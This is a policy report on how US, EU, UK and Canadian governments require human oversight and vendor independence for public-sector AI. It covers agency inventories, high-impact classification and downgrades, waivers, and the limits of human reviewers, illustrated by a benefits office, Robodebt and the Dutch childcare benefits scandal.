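# Implementing human oversight and vendor independence in government AI systems

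## What governments are asked to do

Human oversight and vendor independence are two of the main conditions that governments place on their own use of artificial intelligence (AI). Public agencies use AI to screen benefit claims, assess visa applicants, identify suspects and translate letters, and they buy many of these systems from private companies. Authorities in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have told agencies to keep people in charge of decisions with serious consequences. To varying degrees, they have also told agencies to avoid depending on one supplier and to share the work of governing AI among the offices and professions it affects. These instructions include laws, orders from one part of government to another, and nonbinding advice.

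### A benefits office buys a system

Suppose a benefits office pays housing support to 200,000 households and has enough staff to examine only about one claim in fifty. It buys a system that scores every claim and flags those most likely to contain an error or a false statement. A caseworker reads the file for each flagged claim and decides whether to stop the payment, ask for documents or close the matter. The supplier runs the software on its own servers and changes it several times a year.

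Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can question, correct, override or stop it. In this office, the caseworker who dismisses a bad flag is the visible part of that oversight. But she sees only flagged claims, one at a time, so she cannot tell whether the system misses most fraud or flags one neighbourhood far more often than another. The office also needs institutional oversight, in which someone above her looks at the totals and asks whether the checking works and whether the office should use the system at all.

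Vendor independence is an agency's practical ability to inspect, test, change or leave a supplier's system. Its opposite is vendor lock-in, where leaving would cost so much that the customer stays. If the supplier doubles its price in the fourth year, the agency can refuse only if it has an alternative. To switch, it needs to take its claim histories and settings with it in a form that another company's product can use (portability), and the new product has to work with the agency's payment software (interoperability).

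Collaborative governance means that professions, agencies, levels of government and the affected public share decisions and knowledge about AI. Caseworkers, for example, may know that people with irregular working hours look suspicious on paper. A data scientist can test whether the system penalises them, and a contracting officer can secure the right to run that test. Another agency may already have bought the same product and found the fault.

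### The United States: two memoranda to federal agencies

On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), governs how they buy it. They replaced two Biden administration memoranda, and Brookings, a Washington research institute, saw continuity between the old and new versions. But the new policy is still explicitly meant to speed up adoption. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".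 An official deciding whether to launch a system or test it for another month could cite the new policy for either choice.

M-25-21 places its heaviest duties on high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on interests such as civil rights, access to public programmes, and health and safety. OMB presumes that certain uses meet this test, including decisions on continued eligibility for benefits and the detection of fraud against government services. A federal benefits office would therefore start by presuming that its flagging system is high-impact, and an official who disagreed would have to explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer. Placing a caseworker between the flag and the decision would not by itself rebut the presumption, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

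Agencies must follow minimum risk management practices for high-impact AI. They must test the system before launch, write an impact assessment, monitor performance afterwards and train the operators. They must also ensure human oversight with a fail-safe, offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. Someone inside the agency who took no part in development must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Several of these duties are qualified, with the appeal required only "when appropriate" and the fail-safe only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". Anyone who wants stronger protection will see these qualifiers as loopholes, though an agency with a hundred small tools will see them as reasonable flexibility.

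Agencies had until April 2026 to document the practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. A Chief AI Officer can waive a required practice for a particular system by finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers as far as law and policy allow. Small, short pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. Most agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year.

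M-25-22 addresses the same concerns through contract terms. It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and options to extend older contracts that agencies exercise after that date. Where applicable, the contract must include terms that reduce the risk of lock-in, such as terms on handing over knowledge, moving data and models, rights to code written under the contract, and clear pricing. It must bar the vendor from training publicly or commercially available AI on the agency's non-public data without explicit consent. It must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly, using test data that the agency has defined and the vendor should not be able to see. This is a form of audit right, a contract term that lets the customer or an outside examiner inspect and test a supplier's system. Agencies may let the vendor run the tests instead if they watch closely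 and get results detailed enough to verify.

Under this memorandum, an agency *must* address lock-in in the contract, but in general only *should* raise it in the solicitation, when it has the most bargaining power because it has not yet picked a winner. It *should* work with a departing vendor to carry out the agreed transfers. OMB also wants agencies to make the most of American-made AI, which narrows the choice of replacements that the other terms are meant to protect.

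Both memoranda bind federal executive agencies but not states or cities. This matters for the running example because states administer many American benefits. The memoranda apply to suppliers only through contracts. Neither covers national security systems, and M-25-22 also excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

### The European Union: a binding law with a later start

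The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it binds public bodies and companies directly in every member state. It places duties on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, who uses it. The benefits office is a deployer. The stricter duties apply to high-risk AI, which includes the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, gives determining benefit eligibility as an example of a listed use. A tool that only selects claims for closer review is a less clear case.

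*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence should make them question it. Providers therefore share responsibility for over-reliance with the officials who use the systems.

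Article 26 sets out the duties of buyers, which it calls deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The logs may well be outside their control when the software runs on the supplier's servers. Article 26 gives deployers no right to obtain those logs, so that right has to come from elsewhere, usually the contract.

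Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess a system before first using it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, they must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do to those people, how human oversight will work and how people can complain. They must then notify the national authority that supervises the market. In similar cases they may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This saves work but also lets them substitute the provider's view of the risks for their own.

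None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems intended for public authorities that are already in service when the articles start to apply have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. A benefits office that installed its system in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design would have more than two and a half years before the Act required it to assign a competent overseer.

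The European Union attributed the delay to unfinished technical standards, member states' slowness in setting up national authorities, and the extra cost of going ahead without either. Those are real obstacles, since an agency cannot easily show that it complies with an unfinished standard. The same regulation also lightened some duties. Agencies can now copy parts of an existing data protection assessment into the one that Article 27 requires. Under the general duty to train staff, in force since February 2025, organisations must now support "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26, which requires competent overseers, is unchanged.

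### The United Kingdom: guidance on top, data law beneath

In February 2025 the UK Government (2025) published its *AI Playbook*, which sets out ten principles for officials, including meaningful human control at the right stages, working with commercial colleagues from the start, and openness and collaboration. The *Playbook* says people should validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. Where nobody can review in real time, as with a chatbot, control has to come through testing beforehand and regular checks afterwards. A short version from the UK Government says humans "must validate all high-risk decisions influenced by AI", but this is still guidance. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has more force. It requires central departments, and the arm's-length bodies within its scope, to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions.

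Data protection law sets the binding rules on automated decisions, for public bodies and companies alike. New provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, people affected must be able to make representations, obtain meaningful human intervention and challenge the decision. Another firm, Stevens & Bolton, cites the regulator's draft guidance of March 2026 to explain that the rules cover decisions organisations make without meaningful human involvement. A decision therefore falls outside these rules if a caseworker weighs each flagged claim, but probably not if she approves every flag at a glance. An office that counts such cursory approval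 as a safeguard may be breaking the law without noticing.

### Why the three aims depend on each other

Governments often deal with oversight, purchasing and cooperation in separate documents, under separate officials, but in the benefits office they are closely linked. How well the caseworker can oversee the system depends on the access that the contract secured. Suppose she wants to know why the system flagged a claim. If the supplier treats its scoring method as a trade secret and keeps the logs to itself, she has only the score and her own reading of the file. She can still overrule the score, but she cannot find out whether it rests on an outdated address or on something she has missed.

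Contracting officers rarely have all the knowledge needed to get that access. Someone must know which records later checks will require, how to describe them so that the supplier cannot hand over something useless, and which of the supplier's refusals are legitimate. OMB therefore requires agencies to set up a process for convening a cross-functional team for AI purchases, and suggests members with expertise in acquisition, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, budgeting and law. An agency that lacks such people, or consults them only after signing the contract, will tend to accept the supplier's standard terms.

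Vendor independence also depends on oversight. An office that has built its own set of test claims with known right answers can use them to check its current system every quarter and to compare a rival product. If an office has let its caseworkers forget how to find suspicious claims without the software, it can't check the supplier or keep working while it looks for another, so good exit terms would not help it much.

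Each extra specialist makes meetings harder to schedule, and Barbaccia's complaint about slow procurement has some basis if a minor purchase needs the same committee as a fraud system. OMB's answer is to match the team's time to the complexity and risk of the purchase, which works only if somebody judges the risk correctly at the start.

### From the rule to the caseworker's desk

A requirement from central government passes through seven steps before it results in a properly checked claim, and it can fail at any of them: the central rule, the agency's own policy, the classification of the system, the contract, the installation, the daily review, and the evidence that the review works.

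OMB's memo M-25-21 has to cover thousands of different systems, so its rule on human oversight is general. It calls for oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and leaves agencies to decide what is suitable. Agencies had 270 days to bring their internal policies into line. If an agency's policy repeats the phrase without specifying who reviews what and how long they get, the office using the system, such as a benefits office, has to decide those things itself.

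Whether the special duties apply depends on how the system is classified. A manager could argue that a flag only prompts a person to look, and so is not a principal basis for a decision. The wording leaves some room for this argument. M-25-21 refers to "a principal basis", which allows a decision to have several, but a footnote in M-25-22 paraphrases the same definition as "the primary basis", which allows only one. If the manager's argument prevails, nobody has to write an impact assessment, and the supplier is not asked for the information it would need.

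OMB wants agencies to make a first determination of a system's classification before they go to market, so that vendors know what documentation they will have to provide. If an office classifies its system after signing the contract, it has to ask for logs that the vendor is not obliged to share. During installation, engineers may have to connect the product to a legacy system, an old one still in use that is out of support, hard to update or hard to connect to newer software. If the old system's screen has room only for a score, the caseworker will never see the explanations that the vendor agreed to provide.

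By the time the first flagged claim reaches a caseworker, other people have settled most of what she can do about it. The rest depends on her time, her skill and her standing to disagree. If she has four minutes per claim and a supervisor who questions every dismissed flag, she will seldom use her formal power to override.

Offices can easily fail to check whether these measures work. A common measure is the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that human reviewers change or reject. A rate of 2 per cent might mean that the system is accurate or that the reviewers have stopped reading. To find out which, an office also needs to know how appeals turn out and what caseworkers find when they open a sample of claims that the system did not flag. A practitioner writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that many deployers in Europe think their duties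 are the vendor's job, and warns that they will be judged on whether they can show evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system. An office that discovers in its second year that the supplier holds all of that evidence may have to wait until the contract comes up for renewal to ask for any.

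## Finding and classifying the systems that need oversight

Before the benefits office can give a caseworker the time and authority to check its scoring system, the agency has to know the system exists and decide how much harm it could do. US agencies first list their AI uses in a public inventory, then decide which are high-impact and apply the minimum risk management practices to those. Finally, they report the result, waive a practice, or stop using the system. If a system is left off the list or put in the wrong category, none of the later duties apply to it, and the error is hard to spot because the system never shows up as overdue.

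### What gets onto the list

Federal agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, but even the rate of growth is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105 per cent across 56 agencies, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 per cent across 41. They start from different totals for 2024: Government Executive used 1,757, and Brookings' percentages imply a little over 2,100. Some of the growth also comes from fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 largely because it began to list research projects, as a spokeswoman explained in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. (FedScoop is a news outlet that covers federal technology.)

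Omissions are harder to measure. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, published its first inventory in March 2026, although the requirement dates back to 2020. SBA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that they could not determine why no earlier inventory had appeared, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. In September, SBA's inspector general described a pilot that was missing from the new inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The pilot aimed to detect fraud in pandemic loans, a purpose similar to that of the benefits office's system.

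Other gaps are lawful. The Defense Department does not have to list individual uses, and the intelligence agencies are exempt too. The Justice Department acknowledged that its inventory was incomplete because legal and policy restrictions covered some of the information, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*.

### Five responses to one deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026, a year after OMB issued M-25-21, to put the minimum practices for high-impact AI in place. OMB gave them five options for any system already in use that fell into one of its presumed high-impact categories. The options differ greatly in how much work they require and how much protection remains afterward.

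| Response | What the agency has to do | Minimum practices that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Document each practice, from testing to appeals | All |
| Determine that the use is not high-impact | Notify the Chief AI Officer in writing, publish a summary with reasons, and give OMB the determination on request | None |
| Run it as a pilot | Keep it small and short, and get the Chief AI Officer's certification | Those that are practicable |
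| Waive a practice | Have the Chief AI Officer make a written finding from a risk assessment, report to OMB within 30 days, recertify every year and publish a summary | All except the waived one |
| Stop | Discontinue the AI function safely | None needed |

Chief AI Officers cannot delegate decisions on waivers. A less senior official can determine in writing that a use is not high-impact, and the Chief AI Officer need only receive that determination, though she may reopen it at any time. If the benefits office can't arrange an independent review of its impact assessment, asking for a waiver would mean more paperwork and more attention from OMB than arguing that the system was never high-impact, even though dropping the high-impact label would also remove the testing, monitoring and appeals.

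### What agencies had done by April

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies how they had met OMB's deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had one of the largest tasks. It had 367 AI systems (Oliverio, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services*, 2026) and classed more than half of them as high-impact. By April it had filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. If those four really went out of use, the deadline worked as OMB intended.

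FedScoop compared other agencies' statements with their inventories and found patchier results. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed monitoring protocols still in progress and no completed independent review. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot and had met some requirements for its other two high-impact uses, but it gave no information about appeals for those two. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified an AI records management system as not high-impact. Its one remaining deployed high-impact use still did not meet the requirements, although under OMB's rule a deployed system that doesn't meet them should be turned off.

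The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One was Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI assistants, and the other was Copilot for Microsoft 365, which drafts and searches office documents. The Department of Labor reported full compliance and a single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from text. The General Services Administration said it had not had to terminate any use for non-compliance, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk, so outsiders could not tell which ones the deadline covered.

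The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services (HHS), Justice and Homeland Security (DHS) neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. Their silence matters more in some cases than in others. Commerce had left the high-impact category out of its inventory, and HHS had listed only two high-impact uses, both as pre-deployment. At Justice, however, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment when MeriTalk reported on the department's inventory before the deadline.

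DHS had been through a partial shutdown of more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown did not excuse missing a deadline everyone had known about. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, said agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under the Biden administration's version of the policy.

### What Homeland Security published in July

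DHS posted its updated AI inventory more than three months late. The update listed more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and filled in most of the missing risk management fields. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* also found several changes that removed information.

Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard fields it had completed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to pilot status, and deleted fields that had all read "in-progress". DHS did not explain how it had become a small, short pilot.

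Other entries improved. DHS reclassified a Transportation Security Administration screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact. It gave a written reason for downgrading a visa database, which it described as an advanced search function. It also disclosed the vendor, risks and mitigation measures for ICE's live translation tool. However, that entry showed that ICE had been using the tool since June 2025, a year before the public inventory listed it as in use. DHS also retired ICE's Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated people awaiting immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they were to abscond.

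Tom Bowman of CDT gave the department credit for revisiting the inventory at all, and thought the Answer Engine entry showed that reclassification could work. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) were harsher, concluding in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's own minimal standards. The late update did at least leave a record of the changes, and the deletions came to light because anyone who had kept the January version could compare the two.

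### How a classification can remove the duties

Most of the disputed downgrades depend on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. OMB accepts in a footnote that AI can be part of a sensitive process without meeting that test, and agencies have often relied on this distinction. In the 2025 inventories, agencies listed 445 uses as high-impact, about 12 per cent of the total, and another 110 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

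Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky under the Biden administration's labels, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Another eight uses gained a label. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. These figures suggest that agencies did not abandon the category wholesale, but the downgraded uses include some of the most sensitive tools, such as software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first.

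HHS classifies a much smaller share of its AI uses as high-impact than other big users do. High-impact uses made up 59 per cent of VA's inventory, 36 per cent of Justice's and 23 per cent of DHS's, but two of nearly 450 at HHS, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* It can be hard to tell from outside whether a tool has changed or only its description. In 2024, HHS described a tool that read reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommended which to handle first. The 2025 entry has a different title and covers a very similar tool, but mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. The lower classification may well be right if HHS removed the ranking function, but if it removed only the description, the tool still influences which child's case a worker opens first.

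DHS made a similar argument about ELITE, a tool that the data company Palantir supplies to ICE. According to FedScoop, the department said ELITE was not high-impact because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data". That description is accurate, but it leaves out that an enforcement agency can use addresses to decide which homes officers visit.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave the fullest defence of a narrow reading of "high-impact" in August 2026. Although hiring is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, OPM advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants generally would not qualify, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the decision rests on the official's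 own judgement. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact.

He has a point about caution, since an agency that treats every drafting tool as dangerous will have less time for the dangerous ones. But OPM's argument depends on the official's review being real, and once the agency accepts the argument, practices such as testing, operator training and monitoring, which would show whether the review is real, no longer apply. If the caseworker in the benefits office has four minutes per claim, a manager could classify the system based on a review that hardly takes place, and nobody would have to measure the review.

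SBA's managers also concluded that their fraud pilot was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general thought it was high-impact, and OMB's list does name both loans and fraud detection. SBA has since accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

Energy's Copilot decision is easier to defend because OMB classifies AI by use, and most uses of an office assistant, such as summarising a meeting, don't decide anything about anyone's rights. The decision's weakness is that one licence covers many uses. If an employee asks the same assistant to rank job applicants, that is a different use, and the product's entry will not show it.

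Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would close the loophole, but it would also cover a search box that finds an applicant's file, so it would need lighter requirements for the lowest-risk systems. Under the present test, a credible downgrade needs a system-specific reason that covers what the output is, who sees it, what they do next and what has changed since the last classification. Anex-Ries complained that HHS's justifications were two sentences long.

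### Few waivers, and one very broad power

Waivers have been rare so far. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned from past work. The Energy Department's Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review and reported the waiver to OMB, even though the department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the review was not required. The laboratory's entry gives the public more information than most downgrades do, because it shows which practice the department skipped.

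A revised DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its prohibition on improper large-scale surveillance, as FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reported. OMB's waiver is much narrower, covering only the minimum practices for one specific application at a time. Bowman objected that a DHS waiver could last indefinitely, that the department would not have to tell lawmakers or the public about it, and that the department's privacy and civil rights staff would not review it independently.

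The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so formally DHS cannot use it to avoid OMB's rules. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects a competent official to find a way to explain away any conflict. The government-wide policy does not require such a broad waiver power. The National Archives allows its Chief AI Officer to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

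### A completed form and a working safeguard

Brookings found that agencies had left out some required risk information for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses deployed in 2025. VA's 90 completed entries are a clear improvement, but they record only what VA says it has done. A veteran cannot learn from a "yes" under operator training whether the radiologist reading her scan can recognise the tool's typical mistakes.

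An empty field is also ambiguous, because the agency may have done work that the inventory doesn't show. Friedler noticed that VA had published less about its safeguards in the 2025 inventory than in 2024. She acknowledged that the department might be taking the same care without describing it, but the missing detail made her much less confident. At Customs and Border Protection, staff had apparently done the work on the travellers' identity tool before someone deleted the record.

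The difference is clearest in appeals. OMB lets agencies rely on an existing appeals process, and none of its minimum practices requires an agency to tell people that AI played a part in a decision. The benefits office could therefore truthfully record that it has an appeals process even if a family whose payment stopped doesn't know that their file reached the caseworker because of a score. DHS marked the appeals field for Answer Engine "not applicable", although Bowman thought the tool could contribute to someone being detained or prevented from flying.

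To find out whether a safeguard works, an outsider would need error rates on test cases, the number of people who appealed and won, and the number of problems that monitoring found and staff fixed. The inventory does not require these figures. An inspector general can demand them, but most members of the public can only read the completed form.

### The United Kingdom: publication without a risk level

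The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard applies a wider test than the American one. A tool is in scope if it significantly influences a decision that affects the public, or if it interacts with the public directly. The standard would cover the benefits office's scoring system even if a caseworker made every final decision, because the system determines whose files she reads. The published record describes in plain language what the tool does, who supplied it, what data it uses, how people review its output and how someone can appeal.

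The standard does not assign a risk level, and a weak answer has no automatic consequence. A department that writes "a caseworker considers each flag" has met its duty to publish, even if the caseworker barely looks at the flags. Publication has also been slow. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, though departments have added more since.

In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the digital campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) puts the number of UK public sector AI contracts at more than 1,500, with a reported value of £3.35 billion. The number of contracts can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because several contracts can support one tool and many tools will fall outside the standard. But the difference in scale supports his argument that these systems escape meaningful scrutiny.

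Mackenzie-Gray Scott wants the government to authorise each use separately. An agency would have to keep a system within stated limits and seek new approval before using it for another purpose. High-risk systems would also have an expiry date, and an independent authority answerable to Parliament would enforce the rules. These rules would address a problem Bowman raised about the DHS directive. The directive encourages offices to share AI models, so one office can adopt a model that another tested for a different job, along with a privacy analysis that no longer fits. The rules would cause delays, and a regulator would need enough staff to tell a trivial change of purpose from a serious one.

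### Canada: human involvement tied to impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, links classification to human oversight more directly. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in administrative decisions, so a department cannot exempt a system just because an official signs the decision.

The department first answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about the decision, the people it affects, the data and the system. The score, calculated as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels applies. The levels range from I, for decisions that have little impact and are easy to reverse, to IV, for very serious and irreversible ones. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but at Levels III and IV people must take part at defined points and a human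 must make the final decision. A Level IV system also needs the Treasury Board's approval. The department must publish the assessment results.

Departments score their own systems under this design, so they can still underestimate the impact. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for mitigation, which it can do with well-documented plans, gets a 15 per cent deduction from its impact score. A system that scores 55 per cent, which is in Level III, would then drop to Level II, where a human decision-maker is no longer compulsory.

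People can also disagree about how reversible a decision is. A benefits department could argue that wrongly stopping a housing payment does little lasting harm because it can pay the arrears later, but a family might be evicted before then. Still, if the department publishes its score with the answers behind it, critics can challenge a particular answer, which they can't do with a two-sentence determination.

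### Software that acquires AI after purchase

All three systems work best when an agency sets out to buy or build an AI tool, but suppliers often add AI through an update to existing software. The benefits office might have used the same case management software for eight years before the supplier adds a button that summarises each claim and suggests a next step.

OMB's exclusion for common commercial products probably would not cover that button, because specialised case management software is unlike a word processor and the policy applies to AI functions within larger information systems. If caseworkers come to rely on the suggested next step, the function could well be high-impact. OMB also treats an update as a significant modification if it changes a system's effects enough to make earlier evaluations misleading, and agencies must plan to reassess after such changes. This helps with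 systems already classed as high-impact but does little for software that the agency never considered to be AI. Some agencies published separate lists of commercial AI products for the first time with their 2025 inventories, including chatbots and features built into Adobe software and iPhones. Such a list helps an agency find the new button, but someone still has to ask what staff use it for.

In the UK, an update could bring existing software within the transparency standard if the new feature significantly influences decisions about the public. Departments are expected to revise a tool's record when the tool changes, but this does not help if the tool has no record. Canada has the clearest rule of the three, requiring departments to review the impact assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. That rule also depends on an earlier assessment, or on someone recognising that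 ordinary software has begun to assist with decisions. In the benefits office, that person is probably a caseworker who sees the new button and has no reason to think she should report it.

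## What a human reviewer can and cannot check

Suppose the benefits office has listed its scoring system, classified it correctly and told a caseworker to review every flag. The caseworker opens a hospital cleaner's claim, which has a risk score of 87 out of 100 and a recommendation to stop the household's payments. The recommendation is wrong because the cleaner is paid weekly, and the system compared a month with five paydays to the four-payday month on her application.

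The caseworker could discover this, but not from her screen, which shows only the score, the claimant's details and the size of the payment. The payslips are in a separate document store, and the employer's wage reports are in another agency's database. She could phone the cleaner, who is probably at work. The office allows four minutes per claim. Accepting the recommendation takes one click, but to reject it she must choose a reason code, write a short explanation and wait for a supervisor to approve. The log records her decision and when she made it, but not whether she opened the payslips, so nobody can later tell how carefully she reviewed the claim.

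### What the caseworker needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has collected examples of reviews that failed. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) draws on work by Sterz and colleagues to list four conditions for effective oversight: a way to intervene, enough information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the job. To meet these conditions, a reviewer in a benefits office needs information, competence, time, authority and incentive.

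A risk score shows a caseworker how likely a claim is to contain an error, but not where the error is. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) estimates the cost of that gap by simulation, using data from SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. Some simulated reviewers had only risk scores, while others also had AI flags that pointed to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage figure that did not match a payslip. Under the main assumptions, review with scores alone cost about seven times as much as review with both. But those assumptions favour the flags, because an unguided check takes ten minutes for each part of a case and succeeds half the time, while checking a flag takes five minutes and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Such flags are still largely unproven on real SNAP cases, and they cannot reveal a job that the claimant never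 mentioned.

Explanations can also mislead. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when an incorrect recommendation came with a simple explanation. An explanation like "High risk because of income" might reassure the benefits caseworker without helping her, while "Declared £1,480, employer reported £1,850" would give her two numbers to compare with the payslips.

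A competent reviewer knows both the work and the system's typical mistakes. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, they often lacked the training to interpret its scores. The EDPS recommends showing trainees cases in which the system failed, because research has found that this reduces automation bias. A caseworker who had seen the five-payday mistake in training might recognise it in seconds.

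Without that help, the reviewer needs time. Chohlas-Wood describes one state where experienced caseworkers took just under five minutes to check only a case's income, and about seven and a half minutes for a broader check. Four minutes would barely cover the narrower check and leave no time for a phone call.

Reviewers may have formal authority to change an algorithm's result but be unable to use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

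Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices when they differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded the number they issued, and many went out without a proper check. An office without such targets can still discourage disagreement by making it take more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Labelling data is far removed from deciding a benefit claim, but having to enter a reason code, write an explanation and get a supervisor's approval is extra effort of the same kind.

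### The Dutch childcare benefits case

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. Claims with the highest scores went to an official for manual review. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, *Xenophobic Machines*, found that the official received no information about why a claim had scored high. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory. The official had no way to see when nationality had raised a score, and so could not correct for it.

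The tax administration demanded that parents repay whole years of benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

Better information for reviewers would have prevented only some of this harm. Fraud teams also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agencies, without using the model to select them. The all-or-nothing repayment rule was official policy, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. A reviewer who knew exactly why a claim was flagged would still have had to apply that rule if she found a mistake in the paperwork.

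### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued that such failures are a predictable result of how governments regulate algorithms. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

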